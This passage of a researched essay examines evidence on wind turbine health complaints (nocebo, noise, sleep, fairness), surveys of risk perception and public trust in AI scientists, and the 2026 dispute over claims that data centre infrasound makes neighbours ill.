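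The study also counts complaints about noise and health together, but a person kept awake by the sound of the blades is not evidence for the nocebo effect. Jim Cummings, director of the Acoustic Ecology Institute, objected that the Australian researchers considered only nocebo as an explanation for health effects (Seltenrich 2014, *Wind Turbines*). Some of the complaints stopped after neighbours received double glazing or other protection from noise, which suggests that audible sound was at least partly the cause.

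### The meeting at Trawool

A small group set up the Waubra Foundation in 2010 and named it after a town in Victoria, Australia, with a 128-turbine wind farm, although none of them lived there. Its founding chairman, Peter Mitchell, campaigned with the Landscape Guardians, local groups that had opposed wind farms since the early 2000s, at first mostly over scenery and wildlife. In 2014 Australia's charity regulator withdrew the foundation's status as a health promotion charity because it could not find that the foundation's main activity was preventing or controlling disease.

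*Fomenting Sickness* (Chapman, Joshi and Fry, 2014) examines what happened when campaigners reached a community that had no turbines yet. The energy company Infigen wanted to build 16 turbines at Cherry Tree, near the small Victorian settlement of Trawool. On 28 August 2012, a new local opposition group held a public meeting that drew about 100 people. Two of the speakers described their experiences of owning property near the Waubra wind farm, 230 kilometres away by road. The organisers also showed a Waubra Foundation video in which residents spoke of chest pains and nosebleeds.

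The researchers collected 126 media items about the project, published between November 2011 and February 2013. Forty-one raised concerns about health, and 95 per cent of those appeared after the meeting. They then read the 75 objections sent to the planning tribunal. All but one mentioned health, and 33 named particular symptoms or illnesses, most often poor sleep. Many cited the Waubra Foundation or described families abandoning their homes. One repeated a speaker's claim that he could hear the turbines in his pillow, and six contained the same paragraph.

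The shared wording and repeated anecdotes are good evidence that campaigners supplied much of what the objectors wrote. It is less clear that the meeting created their fear. A local group already existed to organise the meeting, and newspapers would probably have covered the project more as the tribunal hearing approached, even without the meeting. The study had no comparison community. The objectors were self-selected and came from only 43 of the 3,458 homes in the three nearest settlements. They also had a reason to mention health if they expected a tribunal to take illness more seriously than a spoiled view.

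The wind farm did not exist yet, so the study measured fears rather than symptoms. Chapman, Joshi and Fry propose returning once the turbines are running to compare the objectors with people who live equally close but never heard the warnings. That comparison would be a much stronger test if it included medical records from before the turbines arrived.

The paper disclosed that two of the three researchers had ties to the developer. Infigen employed Joshi, and its lawyers paid Chapman for expert advice in the tribunal case. The paper also wrongly implied that one speaker had suffered a head injury before the Waubra turbines started. Chapman and Joshi (2015), in *Corrigendum*, withdrew this and said that "incident" had been mistranscribed as "accident". The ties and the error don't change the counts of articles and objections, but the error is awkward because the paper is about other people's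 unreliable health claims.

### Annoyance and sleep

The best-supported effect of wind turbines on people living nearby comes from audible noise. *Health Effects Related to Wind Turbine Noise Exposure* (Schmidt and Klokker, 2014) reviewed 30 publications and found that annoyance and self-reported sleep disturbance both increased with the sound level. Noise of about 35 decibels seemed tolerable. The review found no statistically significant evidence linking the noise to tinnitus, hearing loss, vertigo or headache. *Perceptions of Wind Turbine Noise and Self-Reported Health in Suburban Residential Areas* (Qu and Tsuchiya, 2021) also found that annoyance increased with the sound level, among 359 people near three British wind farms.

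The effect on sleep may be large at the noisiest homes. A Dutch survey in the review *WHO Environmental Noise Guidelines for the European Region* found that the odds of disturbed sleep were about three times as high above 45 dB(A) as below 30, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.35 to 6.60. Nearly all the evidence comes from cross-sectional surveys, which question people only once and so cannot show that the poor sleep began after the noise did.

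Turbines might be harder to live with than their decibel readings suggest, for ordinary reasons. The sound pulses and varies, so it keeps drawing attention. At night the wind often drops near the ground while still blowing at blade height. Cummings told Seltenrich that a wind farm can then be 10 to 20 decibels louder than its surroundings, even if it is no louder than by day. In Falmouth, Massachusetts, where 41 families formally complained, one resident recalled, "we were all so excited about it until it turned on". Her account does not fit the idea that only people who expected the worst complain. In 2013 a judge limited the town's two turbines to running 12 hours a day, six days a week.

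Studies that measure sleep or health directly have found much less. Health Canada's Community Noise and Health Study added physical measurements to the usual questionnaire, which few turbine surveys have done. According to *Wind Turbine Proximity and Health* (Rott, Almond and Giuntella, 2026), it found no relationship between turbine noise and blood pressure, the stress hormone cortisol, or sleep as recorded by movement sensors. *Health Effects Related to Wind Turbine Sound* describes a much smaller study that recorded the sleep of 27 people for five nights and found no significant difference between the 15 who lived near turbines and the rest. Annoyed people may overestimate how badly they sleep, but movement sensors may also miss some of what makes people feel they slept badly.

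Danish researchers used prescription data instead of questionnaires. They modelled turbine noise at 583,968 addresses and compared residents' use of prescribed sleep medication, adjusting for age, income, education and other differences. The odds of using it were 14 per cent higher where outdoor night-time noise had averaged more than 42 dB(A) over five years, with a confidence interval from 2 per cent lower to 33 per cent higher. The link was strongest among older people. The result is compatible with either a modest effect or no effect at the most exposed homes, and the data leave out people who sleep badly but don't see a doctor.

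### Health before and after the turbines

Comparing people who live near turbines with people who do not has an obvious weakness, since the two groups may differ in other ways. Following the same households over time largely removes it. Rott and colleagues used annual health surveys of more than 120,000 American households from 2011 to 2023. During that period, 532 of the postal areas in the data received their first turbine. The basic calculation is:

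estimated effect = change in households where turbines arrived − change in households elsewhere over the same years

Subtracting the second change removes trends that affect everyone, such as a national rise in anxiety. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths, and the researchers found no sign of diverging trends before the turbines arrived. For 10,000 people exposed to turbines, they estimated:

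| Condition | Usual number of cases | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 969 | +25 | −84 to +134 |
| Depression or anxiety | 1,194 | +60 | −58 to +177 |
| Headaches | 1,298 | −40 | −163 to +83 |

None of the changes differs reliably from zero. Households also did not start spending more on painkillers or sleep aids. This is a useful check because shopping records do not depend on what people say about their health.

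These households knew about their turbines, so the figures would include any lasting illness caused by fear or sound. The study is therefore evidence against widespread harm from either. It is much weaker evidence about the closest homes, because the turbines were typically six kilometres from the centre of an area's population. Within three kilometres, the researchers could reliably detect an increase only if cases rose by at least a quarter to a third above the usual number, so a few badly affected families beside a turbine would not show up in the results.

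German data give a similar result for health. *Wind turbine proximity and health-related quality of life in Germany* matched people who gained a turbine between 1.5 and 6 kilometres away with similar people who did not, from 2002 to 2022, and found no average decline. Rott and colleagues report that Krekel, Rode and Roth also found no significant effect in Germany on physical or mental health, visits to the doctor or hours of sleep.

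*Wind Turbine Externalities and Well-Being* (Krekel and Zerrahn, 2017) compared the life satisfaction of German households before and after turbines went up nearby, using data on more than 20,000 installations. Satisfaction fell among people within about four kilometres, but the effect faded after five years at most. This is compatible with the findings on health, because a person can resent the view, the noise or the way a council made its decision, and be less content as a result, without developing insomnia or headaches.

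The most troubling result comes from *The Impact of Wind Farms on Suicide* (Zou, 2017), which examined more than 800 American wind farm installations between 2001 and 2013 and found a significant increase in suicide afterwards. Rott and colleagues put the increase at 2 per cent, concentrated among teenagers and people over 80. The increase appeared mainly in months when the wind blew more often along the line between the wind farm and the county, in either direction. Zou takes this as a sign that low-frequency noise was responsible. This is a clever test because fear of turbines should not depend on wind direction.

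Rott and colleagues did not find the same pattern in their health data, even when they copied much of Zou's design. They do not claim to refute Zou, because their data cover common conditions rather than deaths and are yearly rather than monthly. But Zou counted whole counties as exposed if any part lay within 25 kilometres of a wind farm, and at such distances most residents would hear little or nothing. It would also be surprising if wind farms affected suicide without a detectable effect on depression, anxiety or sleep. Zou's finding deserves another test on death records, but it is not enough on its own to conclude that wind farms cause suicides.

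### Fairness as an explanation

An Australian landowner who hosted turbines could earn up to 15,000 dollars a year for each one, while neighbours who saw and heard them often got nothing. Many researchers think that grievances like this explain much of the opposition to wind farms. They distinguish benefit sharing, which gives neighbours part of the income, from procedural fairness, which means giving the people affected a proper hearing when others make the decision. In their book chapter *The psychogenics of wind turbine complaints*, Chapman and Crichton list conditions that tend to provoke outrage about a risk, and wind farms often meet three of them: people did not choose the exposure, it falls on some people and not on others, and the decision process does not respond to their demands.

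Surveys broadly support this account. Rott and colleagues cite a review of three decades of research in which people who opposed energy projects tended to feel unfairly treated and to distrust developers. They also cite a national survey of Americans living near turbines, most of whom had a favourable opinion of the turbines. Those who did not were concerned mainly about property values and the view, rather than health.

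Chapman, Joshi and Fry contrast Cherry Tree with Coonooer Bridge, another Victorian wind farm approved at about the same time, whose developer shared income among the neighbours. They quote a scientist from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, who often found that opposition was "based more on concerns about process". But they don't count the objections at Coonooer Bridge, and the two wind farms may also have differed in many ways besides money. Local ownership did not prevent complaints at Leonards Hill, where a community-owned wind farm with only two turbines drew six complainants and an organised campaign.

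This evidence is fairly good on why people oppose wind farms but weak on why some feel ill. Someone who comes to hate a wind farm may decide afterwards that the consultation was a sham. Payment may make people more tolerant, or only less willing to complain. A convincing test would offer consultation or a share of the income to some communities, chosen at random, and then track both complaints and symptoms. Rott and colleagues list experiments with compensation and public participation among the work still to do. Developers need not wait for the results, since there are other good reasons to consult people.

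### How the claim spread

Australians who objected to wind farms in the early 2000s talked mostly about scenery, birds and money. As late as 2004, a newspaper remarked that objectors who raised doubtful health claims had "done themselves few favours". Yet infrasound was already available as an explanation for illness. British newspapers had been running stories about its dangers since the 1960s, including one in 1974 headlined "The silent killer all around us".

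Doctors then connected symptoms with turbines. In 2004 David Iser, a general practitioner in Victoria, sent 25 questionnaires to households near the Toora wind farm. Of the 20 respondents, 12 reported no health problems and three reported problems he called major. He never published the survey, but opponents cited it for years. Pierpont named the illness, and internet searches linking turbines with "syndrome" and "health" began to rise together in 2008.

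Campaigners publicized the name in particular places. The November 2009 advertisement that Chapman and colleagues cite filled a page of Waubra's local newspaper and listed 12 common symptoms of "Wind Turbine Syndrome also known as Waubra Disease", including poor sleep, headaches and dizziness. The Waubra Foundation followed in 2010 with a website, interviews and videos like the one at Trawool.

The media also spread the claim, as part of what researchers call the social amplification of risk. According to a study that Chapman and colleagues cite, 94 per cent of Ontario newspaper articles about wind farms between 2007 and 2011 had themes of dread. Scientific publishing may have helped spread the claim too. Rott and colleagues counted the citations and media attention that 60 papers on turbines and health received, and found that papers reporting harm got a disproportionate share, especially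 if they relied on simple correlations. But they counted annoyance as a harm, so some of the widely cited papers reporting harm were probably right.

Governments responded with inquiries. The Australian Senate held two, in 2011 and 2012, and the country's main medical research agency reviewed the evidence in 2010 and 2014, finding little sign of direct harm both times. Concern in Canada led to the Health Canada study. The order of these events does not prove that each caused the next, and governments had good reason to investigate when their citizens said they were ill. Chapman, Joshi and Fry report that by 2014, decision-makers had found the evidence insufficient in every Australian planning case that had considered wind turbine syndrome, yet objectors were still raising health or noise in most cases.

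## Surveys of how people judge risks and whom they believe about AI

Campaigners and newspapers spread the claim about turbines to many people who had never lived near one, and surveys can measure how many of them believe it. Surveys are also the main evidence on how much the public worries about AI and trusts the scientists who work on it. They are much better for counting opinions than for finding out where those opinions came from.

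### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began asking people to rate many hazards on the same set of scales, such as how fatal the consequences are, whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, and whether it is new. The researchers average the ratings for each hazard and look for scales that rise and fall together. For example, hazards that people rate as fatal also tend to be rated as killing many people at once, so one underlying factor can largely replace both scales.

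Slovic found that two factors, dread and "unknown risk", explained much of the pattern. *High impact low probability events* describes dread as a combination of fear, the potential for catastrophe and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. Unknown risk, or unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, that people cannot observe, or that cause harm after a delay. *Mapping acceptance* explains that Slovic plotted hazards on a "cognitive map" with one factor on each axis. Nuclear power is the classic example of a hazard that scores high on both, and *An Integrated Approach to Nuclear Risk Governance in Decommissioning* links the two factors to public anxiety about radiation, nuclear waste and accidents.

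This work gave researchers a less dismissive account of why the public and experts disagree about risk. Experts judge risks mostly by estimated deaths. Laypeople also reasonably consider whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe, whether anyone can control it, and whether it threatens future generations.

The largest retest supports dread more than unfamiliarity. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 hazards on nine scales. Two components captured almost 80 per cent of the variation in the scales, but the first did most of the work. It consisted largely of dread, and its correlation with how risky people considered each hazard was 0.82. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in perceived risk that goes with the first component:

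r² = 0.82² ≈ 0.67, or about two-thirds

The second component explained barely more of the scales' variation than the third, fourth or fifth. It also did not correspond neatly to unfamiliarity, because newness and being unknown to the people exposed were at least as closely related to the first component. All nine scales predicted 82 per cent of the variation in perceived risk. Hussain and colleagues raised this to 91 per cent by adding data on the words people associate with each hazard, so the nine scales leave out something that matters to people.

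Another retest, *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), did reproduce both of Slovic's factors, but for half of the hazards, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor.

These percentages describe differences between hazards after the researchers averaged over people, so they cannot explain why one resident fears a wind farm and a neighbour does not. Dread and perceived risk are also nearly the same judgement. Somebody who says they dread a hazard will probably call it risky too, and the correlation does not show that the dread came first.

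### Where infrasound and AI fall on the map

By these definitions, turbine infrasound should rank high on unfamiliarity and only moderately high on dread. People cannot hear it, many did not know of it before the dispute, and they do not choose to be exposed. But hardly anyone expects it to kill many people at once, and most symptoms blamed on it are common. Few respondents in the Finnish survey thought infrasound was a serious risk to their own health. News coverage can make people dread a hazard more, though. Crichton and colleagues cite research which found that stories about wind farms contained "fright factors", features likely to make readers afraid.

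AI plausibly scores high on both factors. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) treats it as a typical example of a new hazard that people feel unable to control, and some people predict catastrophic harms from it. But "AI" covers so many things that a single point on the map would leave out most of what people think.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) avoided this by asking 1,100 people about particular things AI might do within ten years. They rated how likely each was, how risky, how beneficial, and how good or bad overall. In these results, a negative number means a low average rating:

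| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68% | 68% | −27% | −66% |
| supervises our private life | 56% | 67% | −28% | −51% |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18% | 57% | −24% | −46% |
| destroys humanity | −20% | 42% | −29% | −43% |

The respondents rated the destruction of humanity as less risky than the supervision of their private lives. Since destruction would be far worse, they probably rated it lower because they thought it unlikely. Answers to a survey question about "risk" can therefore combine severity with probability, and different people may weigh the two differently.

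Yet how likely people thought a scenario was did not significantly predict how favourably they judged it, according to PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*. Perceived benefit was by far the strongest predictor, followed by perceived risk, and together they explained more than 96 per cent of the variation. One of the researchers wondered whether the gloomy ratings reflected "German Angst" or the choice of topics, and wanted to repeat the study in other countries.

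It is also unclear whether people fear AI because it is unfamiliar. *Between AI fear and digital agency*, a survey experiment with 1,800 participants, found that people unfamiliar with generative AI were more afraid of AI's power over knowledge, including its ability to blur real and synthetic content. Tech-savvy people saw less risk. But Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that in Gallup's polling, people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. Both findings could be right, since the keenest users in any country may be its least worried citizens, and rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, including their news coverage and the kinds of jobs people stand to lose. Using a chatbot every day also doesn't make someone familiar with what AI might do in ten years.

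### Amplification, outrage and the loss of trust

Slovic's map describes how people see a hazard at one time. The social amplification of risk framework, which Roger Kasperson, Slovic and others proposed in 1988, describes how their view changes as news of the hazard spreads. Journalists, campaigners, officials and friends choose which parts of the news to pass on, repeat some of them and add their own interpretation. The public's reaction can then have effects that the hazard did not have, such as protests, official inquiries or falling house prices. The same process can also make a risk seem smaller, as when people treat a dangerous road as normal.

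The idea of wind turbine syndrome passed from doctors to campaigners, newspapers and official inquiries, which fits this account well. Experimental evidence also supports one part of the account. Crichton and colleagues describe a study in which people who had watched a television report about the supposed dangers of Wi-Fi became more worried about electromagnetic fields and were more likely to report symptoms after a sham Wi-Fi signal.

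Critics object that "amplification" implies a true level of risk, usually the experts' estimate, from which the public departs. Treating expert estimates as the true level is reasonable for turbine infrasound, which researchers have measured and tested, but much less so for existential risk from AI, where experts disagree enormously. The framework can also be fitted to almost any history afterwards, because a large reaction counts as amplification and a small one as attenuation, and it would have predicted neither.

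Peter Sandman, an American specialist in risk communication, explained strong reactions to small hazards with the slogan "risk = hazard + outrage". Hazard is how much harm is likely, and outrage is how upset people are about the way they came to face it, for instance because nobody asked them or because officials brushed them off. The two have no common unit, so they can't literally be added, but the distinction is useful. Some people near wind farms, for example, complain that the developer treated them unfairly, and an engineer who only repeats that the hazard is small has not answered them.

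Sandman and colleagues tested the idea with invented news stories. Readers judged a risk to be greater when the story described distrustful residents and unresponsive officials, even though the facts about the risk were the same. The effect was clear when the contrast between the stories was extreme but not when it was moderate. Readers of an invented story have no home or family at stake, so the experiments may understate the effect in a real dispute, or may measure something different.

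Hazard and outrage are harder to separate in practice than in the slogan. If officials evade questions about a leak, residents have some reason to suspect it is worse than they have heard, so their anger rests partly on evidence. A company that soothed outrage without reducing the hazard could leave people calmer but less safe.

Slovic also argued that trust is easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. He asked people to imagine various events at a nuclear power plant and rate how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news changed their trust more than good news did. This is partly because bad events, such as accidents, are definite and visible, while good management mostly produces uneventful days. The response can be rational, because a badly run plant also has many uneventful days, so one more is only weak evidence that a plant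 is well run.

The principle is less secure as a general law. Good and bad events are hard to match for size, so a list that compares a serious accident with a routine inspection will almost automatically produce an asymmetry. People were also predicting how they would feel, and they may react differently to real events. A later British survey on genetically modified food, by Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon, again found that bad events counted for more, but it also found that people's existing attitudes affected how they responded to each event. A discredited warning about AI might therefore have little effect on the trust of people who already agree with the person who gave it, while confirming the suspicions of people who never agreed.

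### Who believes false claims about wind farms

Kevin Winter, Matthew Hornsey and colleagues surveyed more than 6,000 people about false or misleading claims about wind farms. The University of Hohenheim's *Wind energy* (2024) reports that over a quarter of respondents in representative samples from Australia, Britain and the United States agreed with a variety of these claims. About 20 per cent believed statements about health risks, and up to 40 per cent suspected secret arrangements and manipulated information. The figures were slightly lower in Germany.

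The share of people who believe the health claims is far larger than the share of neighbours who complain about wind farms, or of Finnish residents who blamed symptoms on infrasound, so most believers evidently do not think that turbines have made them ill. Even so, people who agreed with the false claims were less supportive of policies to expand wind power and more willing to protest against new turbines.

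The best predictor of agreement was a conspiracist worldview, a general tendency to suspect hidden plots behind events. Scientific knowledge made hardly any difference, and education made none. The researchers were surprised that the same people accepted claims on different subjects. For example, people who thought turbines were harmful to health were also more likely to think they were a waste of money.

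Some of these findings are not very surprising. A person who suspects conspiracies everywhere will, almost by definition, agree that there are secret arrangements about wind farms. Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a survey, which would make their answers to unrelated claims correlate. And a person who already dislikes wind farms might accept any argument against them. Even so, the weak role of knowledge and education counts against the assumption that believers merely lack the facts.

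Winter concludes that facts alone will probably achieve little when they don't fit people's worldviews, and suggests campaigns that emphasise personal benefits, such as a financial share in the project. The surveys don't test campaigns based on facts or on personal benefits. A fact could still change someone's mind even if people who know more science are, on average, no less likely to believe the claims.

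### How worried people are about AI

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 US adults, in which 64 per cent said that AI in the United States was developing too quickly. A quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

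Question wording affects such results, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of randomly recruited respondents and found more people negative than positive in every one. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2026, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 per cent were more excited, and 37 per cent chose the middle option. A Quinnipiac University poll offered a blunter choice, and 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good, while 34 per cent expected the reverse. Many people with mildly favourable views clearly choose the middle option when it is offered, but the negative side is larger either way.

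Concern has also grown. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, concerned respondents outnumbered excited ones by about two to one, compared with more than five to one in 2026. The earlier version used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a short definition, which may account for a little of the change.

In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that 73 per cent of Americans believe there is such a risk. That is fair if even a very small risk counts, but the question did not measure how likely people think the threat is, and "could potentially" includes remote possibilities. A parent may be concerned about a rare disease without expecting their child to catch it. The German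 respondents who rated the destruction of humanity as unlikely could also have said they were concerned.

Worrying about an AI catastrophe need not make people worry less about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in experiments described by the University of Zurich that people who read apocalyptic warnings about AI stayed alert to its present dangers.

American attitudes toward AI are atypical. Gallup found more positive than negative feeling about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Any general theory that the public has heard too many or too few warnings about AI would have to explain why the balance differs so much between countries.

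### Trust in AI scientists

Worry about a technology is different from distrust of the people who study it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania measured the latter between 2023 and 2025, using national samples of roughly 1,500 to 1,700 American adults. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared answers to the same 13 questions about AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Five of the questions illustrate the pattern, scored from 1 to 5 with higher numbers more favourable:

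| | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Have their mistakes caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |

Walter and colleagues attribute AI scientists' poorer overall rating mainly to a belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. That item received the lowest score, but the gap between AI scientists and scientists in general was slightly larger on trustworthiness (0.59 points) than on unintended consequences (0.52), and just as large on shared values. The gap on competence was only 0.26. People seem to accept that AI scientists are competent, but to question whether they are careful and whose interests they serve.

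Political ideology explained only 2 per cent of the variation in views of AI scientists in 2025, compared with 17 per cent for scientists in general and 31 per cent for climate scientists in 2023. Media habits also predicted views of AI scientists less well. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, lead author Dror Walter said that AI had not become politicised, "at least not yet".

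By late 2026 Democrats were more worried than Republicans about AI itself. In the AP-NORC poll 76 per cent of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks very serious. Pew found a much smaller gap, at 56 to 49 per cent. These polls asked about the technology and compared parties, while Annenberg asked about scientists and compared ideologies, so the results do not contradict each other. Liberals had slightly more favourable views of AI scientists than conservatives did, yet Democrats are the more worried party. Warnings about AI could still become a sign of party loyalty, as warnings about climate change did, and that would make them harder to judge on their merits.

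The average score for trustworthiness barely changed between February 2024 (2.99) and February 2025 (2.97), although more Americans were using AI. Walter and colleagues infer that the low ratings reflect more than the temporary alarm that new technologies often cause. One year is a short time for such alarm to fade, but Pew's figures for 2026 suggest that general concern about AI had not faded by then.

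### Whom people believe about the risks

The Annenberg results might reflect belief in warnings about AI rather than distrust of them. The term "AI scientists" covers people who build the systems, people who warn about them, and many who do both. A respondent who has heard and believed the warnings has a good reason to say that AI science causes unintended consequences. Respondents who have little trust in the builders could therefore have high trust in their critics.

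Trust in governments on AI is also low. Only 31 per cent of adults in the AP-NORC poll approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI. Asked which party would handle it better, 23 per cent chose the Democrats, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent said neither could do a good job. These questions again measure whom people trust to manage AI well, not whom they trust to tell the truth about it. Someone might expect Congress to write poor laws and still believe test results from a government laboratory. A more informative survey would show people the same specific warning, randomly attributed to an AI company, a government institute or a university researcher, and ask how far they believed it. The answers might also depend on the message. When a company admits that its own product is dangerous, some people will believe it because the admission seems to go against the company's interest,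 and others will suspect that it is advertising how powerful the product is.

Whom people believe matters more for AI than for infrasound because AI experts rarely disagree about facts that a listener could look up. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides differed over forecasts and over what causes what, but rarely over present facts. For example, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree on the current state of the technology and agree that human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast more capable systems will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

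Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and Koçak and colleagues analysed only what the guests said, which may not be what convinced them. Still, the result makes sense, because a listener who cannot check a forecast has to judge it by the forecaster's record and apparent motives, and the public already rates AI scientists poorly on motives.

### Did earlier weak claims cause the distrust?

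A low score for trust in AI scientists cannot show that wind turbine syndrome, or any other weak claim, lowered it. The Annenberg survey had no questions about which alarms people remembered or whether they thought those alarms were false. People could distrust AI scientists because of job losses, dislike of technology companies, or something they saw a chatbot do.

Suppose a survey did find that people who remembered more false alarms trusted warnings about AI less. The false alarms might have made them sceptical, but sceptical people might also be quicker to notice and remember false alarms. A conspiracist worldview could also produce both answers. Someone with that worldview might dismiss official reassurances about turbines and official warnings about AI for the same reason, without one judgment having affected the other.

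*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* notes that people who find one kind of technological hazard threatening tend to feel the same about others. Believers in wind turbine syndrome might therefore show the opposite pattern and worry more than average about AI. A survey that averaged them with people who had seen the claim collapse could find no relationship, even if the second group had lost trust.

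Researchers could learn more by measuring trust before and after a well-known claim was discredited, and comparing people who heard the news with people who did not, much as the American household study did with turbines. They would still have to account for differences between people who follow such news and people who don't, and for other AI developments between the two surveys.

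## The data centre infrasound claim of 2026

In early 2026 the musician and audio engineer Benn Jordan released a half-hour YouTube video, *Datacenters Behaving Like Acoustic Weapons*. He argued that infrasound from data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI and other online services, was making people nearby ill. The symptoms he listed included nausea, vertigo, anxiety and poor sleep. They closely resembled those Pierpont had blamed on wind turbines. Some communities were already asking about low-frequency noise from data centres. Perry Village's *Low Frequency Concerns* (2025), a handout from a village in Ohio, said that World Health Organization guidelines recognise low-frequency noise as a possible cause of disturbed sleep but do not mention data centres.

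On 19 April, Andy Masley, a former physics teacher who writes about AI and the environment, published a very long rebuttal of the video, *Contra Benn Jordan, data center (and all) sub-audible infrasound issues are fake* (Masley, 2026). He quoted the video in detail and wrote that it seemed to be the most popular piece of media about data centres so far that year. Jordan answered him. Ketan Joshi, who had worked in the Australian wind industry during the turbine dispute and co-wrote the study of Trawool, then criticised them both.

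### What Jordan measured

Jordan recorded at Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, and at a bitcoin mine in Granbury, Texas. The mine is full of computers and cooling fans, like a data centre, but its computers produce cryptocurrency rather than run AI. He also recorded in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region, for comparison.

At Colossus he reported infrasound about 10 decibels stronger than the lowest audible rumble. He found more infrasound in Memphis and Granbury than in the oil region, and said the levels were so far above the background that a figure "like 25,000% higher" made little practical sense. If he meant sound pressure, that is a factor of 251:

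20 × log₁₀(251) ≈ 48 decibels

Masley doubts that cooling and power equipment could raise infrasound by so much. He suspects that the background infrasound was too weak for Jordan's equipment to register, which would make the ratio meaningless. If Jordan was comparing energy instead of pressure, the increase would be only 24 decibels, which would be less surprising.

An increase in decibels is a ratio, so it doesn't show how strong the infrasound was. The threshold of hearing at 10 hertz is about 97 decibels. An increase of 48 decibels over a background of 30 would give 78, which people would not hear, but the same increase over a background of 60 would give 108, which they would. Jordan's reading at Colossus appears to be on a digital recorder's internal scale, and nobody can convert it into sound pressure without knowing how he calibrated the recorder.

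In his reply, *the altruists have arrived*, Jordan (2026) explained that ordinary microphones lose sensitivity at the lowest frequencies by amounts that vary with temperature, so he has to recalibrate before every measurement. He is trying to build a better and cheaper instrument. This difficulty is a reason for caution about his own comparisons between sites.

### The loudspeaker test

Jordan also ran an experiment with more than 100 people at a synthesizer convention. Each participant sat in a closed room for three minutes, looking at a painting of an owl and listening to recorded music, with or without infrasound from a very large loudspeaker. Jordan aimed for 25 to 30 per cent of the amplitude he had recorded near the data centres. He told participants that the painting and the recording were haunted, and changed the story as he went along. Participants then rated how they felt from 0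 to 10.

Among the 74 people Jordan kept in the analysis, average discomfort was 1.2 without infrasound and 4.8 with it, while average nausea was 0.9 and 1.2 respectively. The infrasound group scored lower on a few measures, such as how "creeped out" people felt. Jordan told viewers not to make too much of the nausea result. But he concluded that even a sceptic would find it hard to deny that raised infrasound lowers people's quality of life, and that it needs monitoring and regulation as much as air or water quality does.

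The ghost story did prime people to feel strange, as Masley objects, but both groups heard one, so the story alone cannot explain why one group felt worse. His better objection is that people could probably tell when the loudspeaker was on. Jordan said he sometimes knew because he saw water vibrating in a bottle, and when he put a piece of camera equipment on the floor he called the effect "kind of scary". Large loudspeakers also tend to produce audible overtones and rattles. Someone who has just heard that a room is haunted may well feel uncomfortable when the floor trembles.

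Jordan tried to deal with this by excluding anyone who mentioned a vibration or seemed suspicious, along with sessions in which he knew whether the infrasound was on. The aim was sensible, but people who felt a vibration would mostly have been in the infrasound group, so excluding them meant the two groups were no longer comparable. Others may have felt a vibration without saying so. Jordan also relied on his own judgement about who seemed suspicious.

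At first Masley also argued that so many ratings would produce several significant differences by chance. With the 14 ratings he lists and the usual 5 per cent threshold, the expected number is 14 × 0.05 = 0.7. A gap of 3.6 points in discomfort is also too large to attribute to chance unless the ratings varied enormously. Something in that room probably bothered people. As with the Polish students who noticed a change in their classroom, the most likely cause is sound or vibration they could perceive. The test therefore provides very little evidence about infrasound they could not perceive.

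### Masley's case against the video

Much of Masley's post is about the papers Jordan showed on screen in this video and an earlier one on infrasound. One was the questionnaire from the Finnish project, whose laboratory tests found no sign that infrasound caused the reported symptoms. Another came from Goldsmiths College in London, where 79 people each spent 50 minutes in a room with infrasound, electromagnetic fields, both or neither. Jordan said that participants had more strange experiences with infrasound, an average of 5.2 against 3.7. The researchers had found no reliable difference between the conditions and thought suggestibility was the simplest explanation for the experiences.

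When Jordan described symptoms near data centres, he showed a Dutch survey of people who hear a persistent hum. Masley points out that the survey did not mention data centres and the researchers did not measure the sound in anyone's home. Jordan also cited vibroacoustic disease, a condition that a small Portuguese group attributes to long exposure to low-frequency noise. Britain's Health Protection Agency concluded in 2010 that the disease had not gained clinical recognition.

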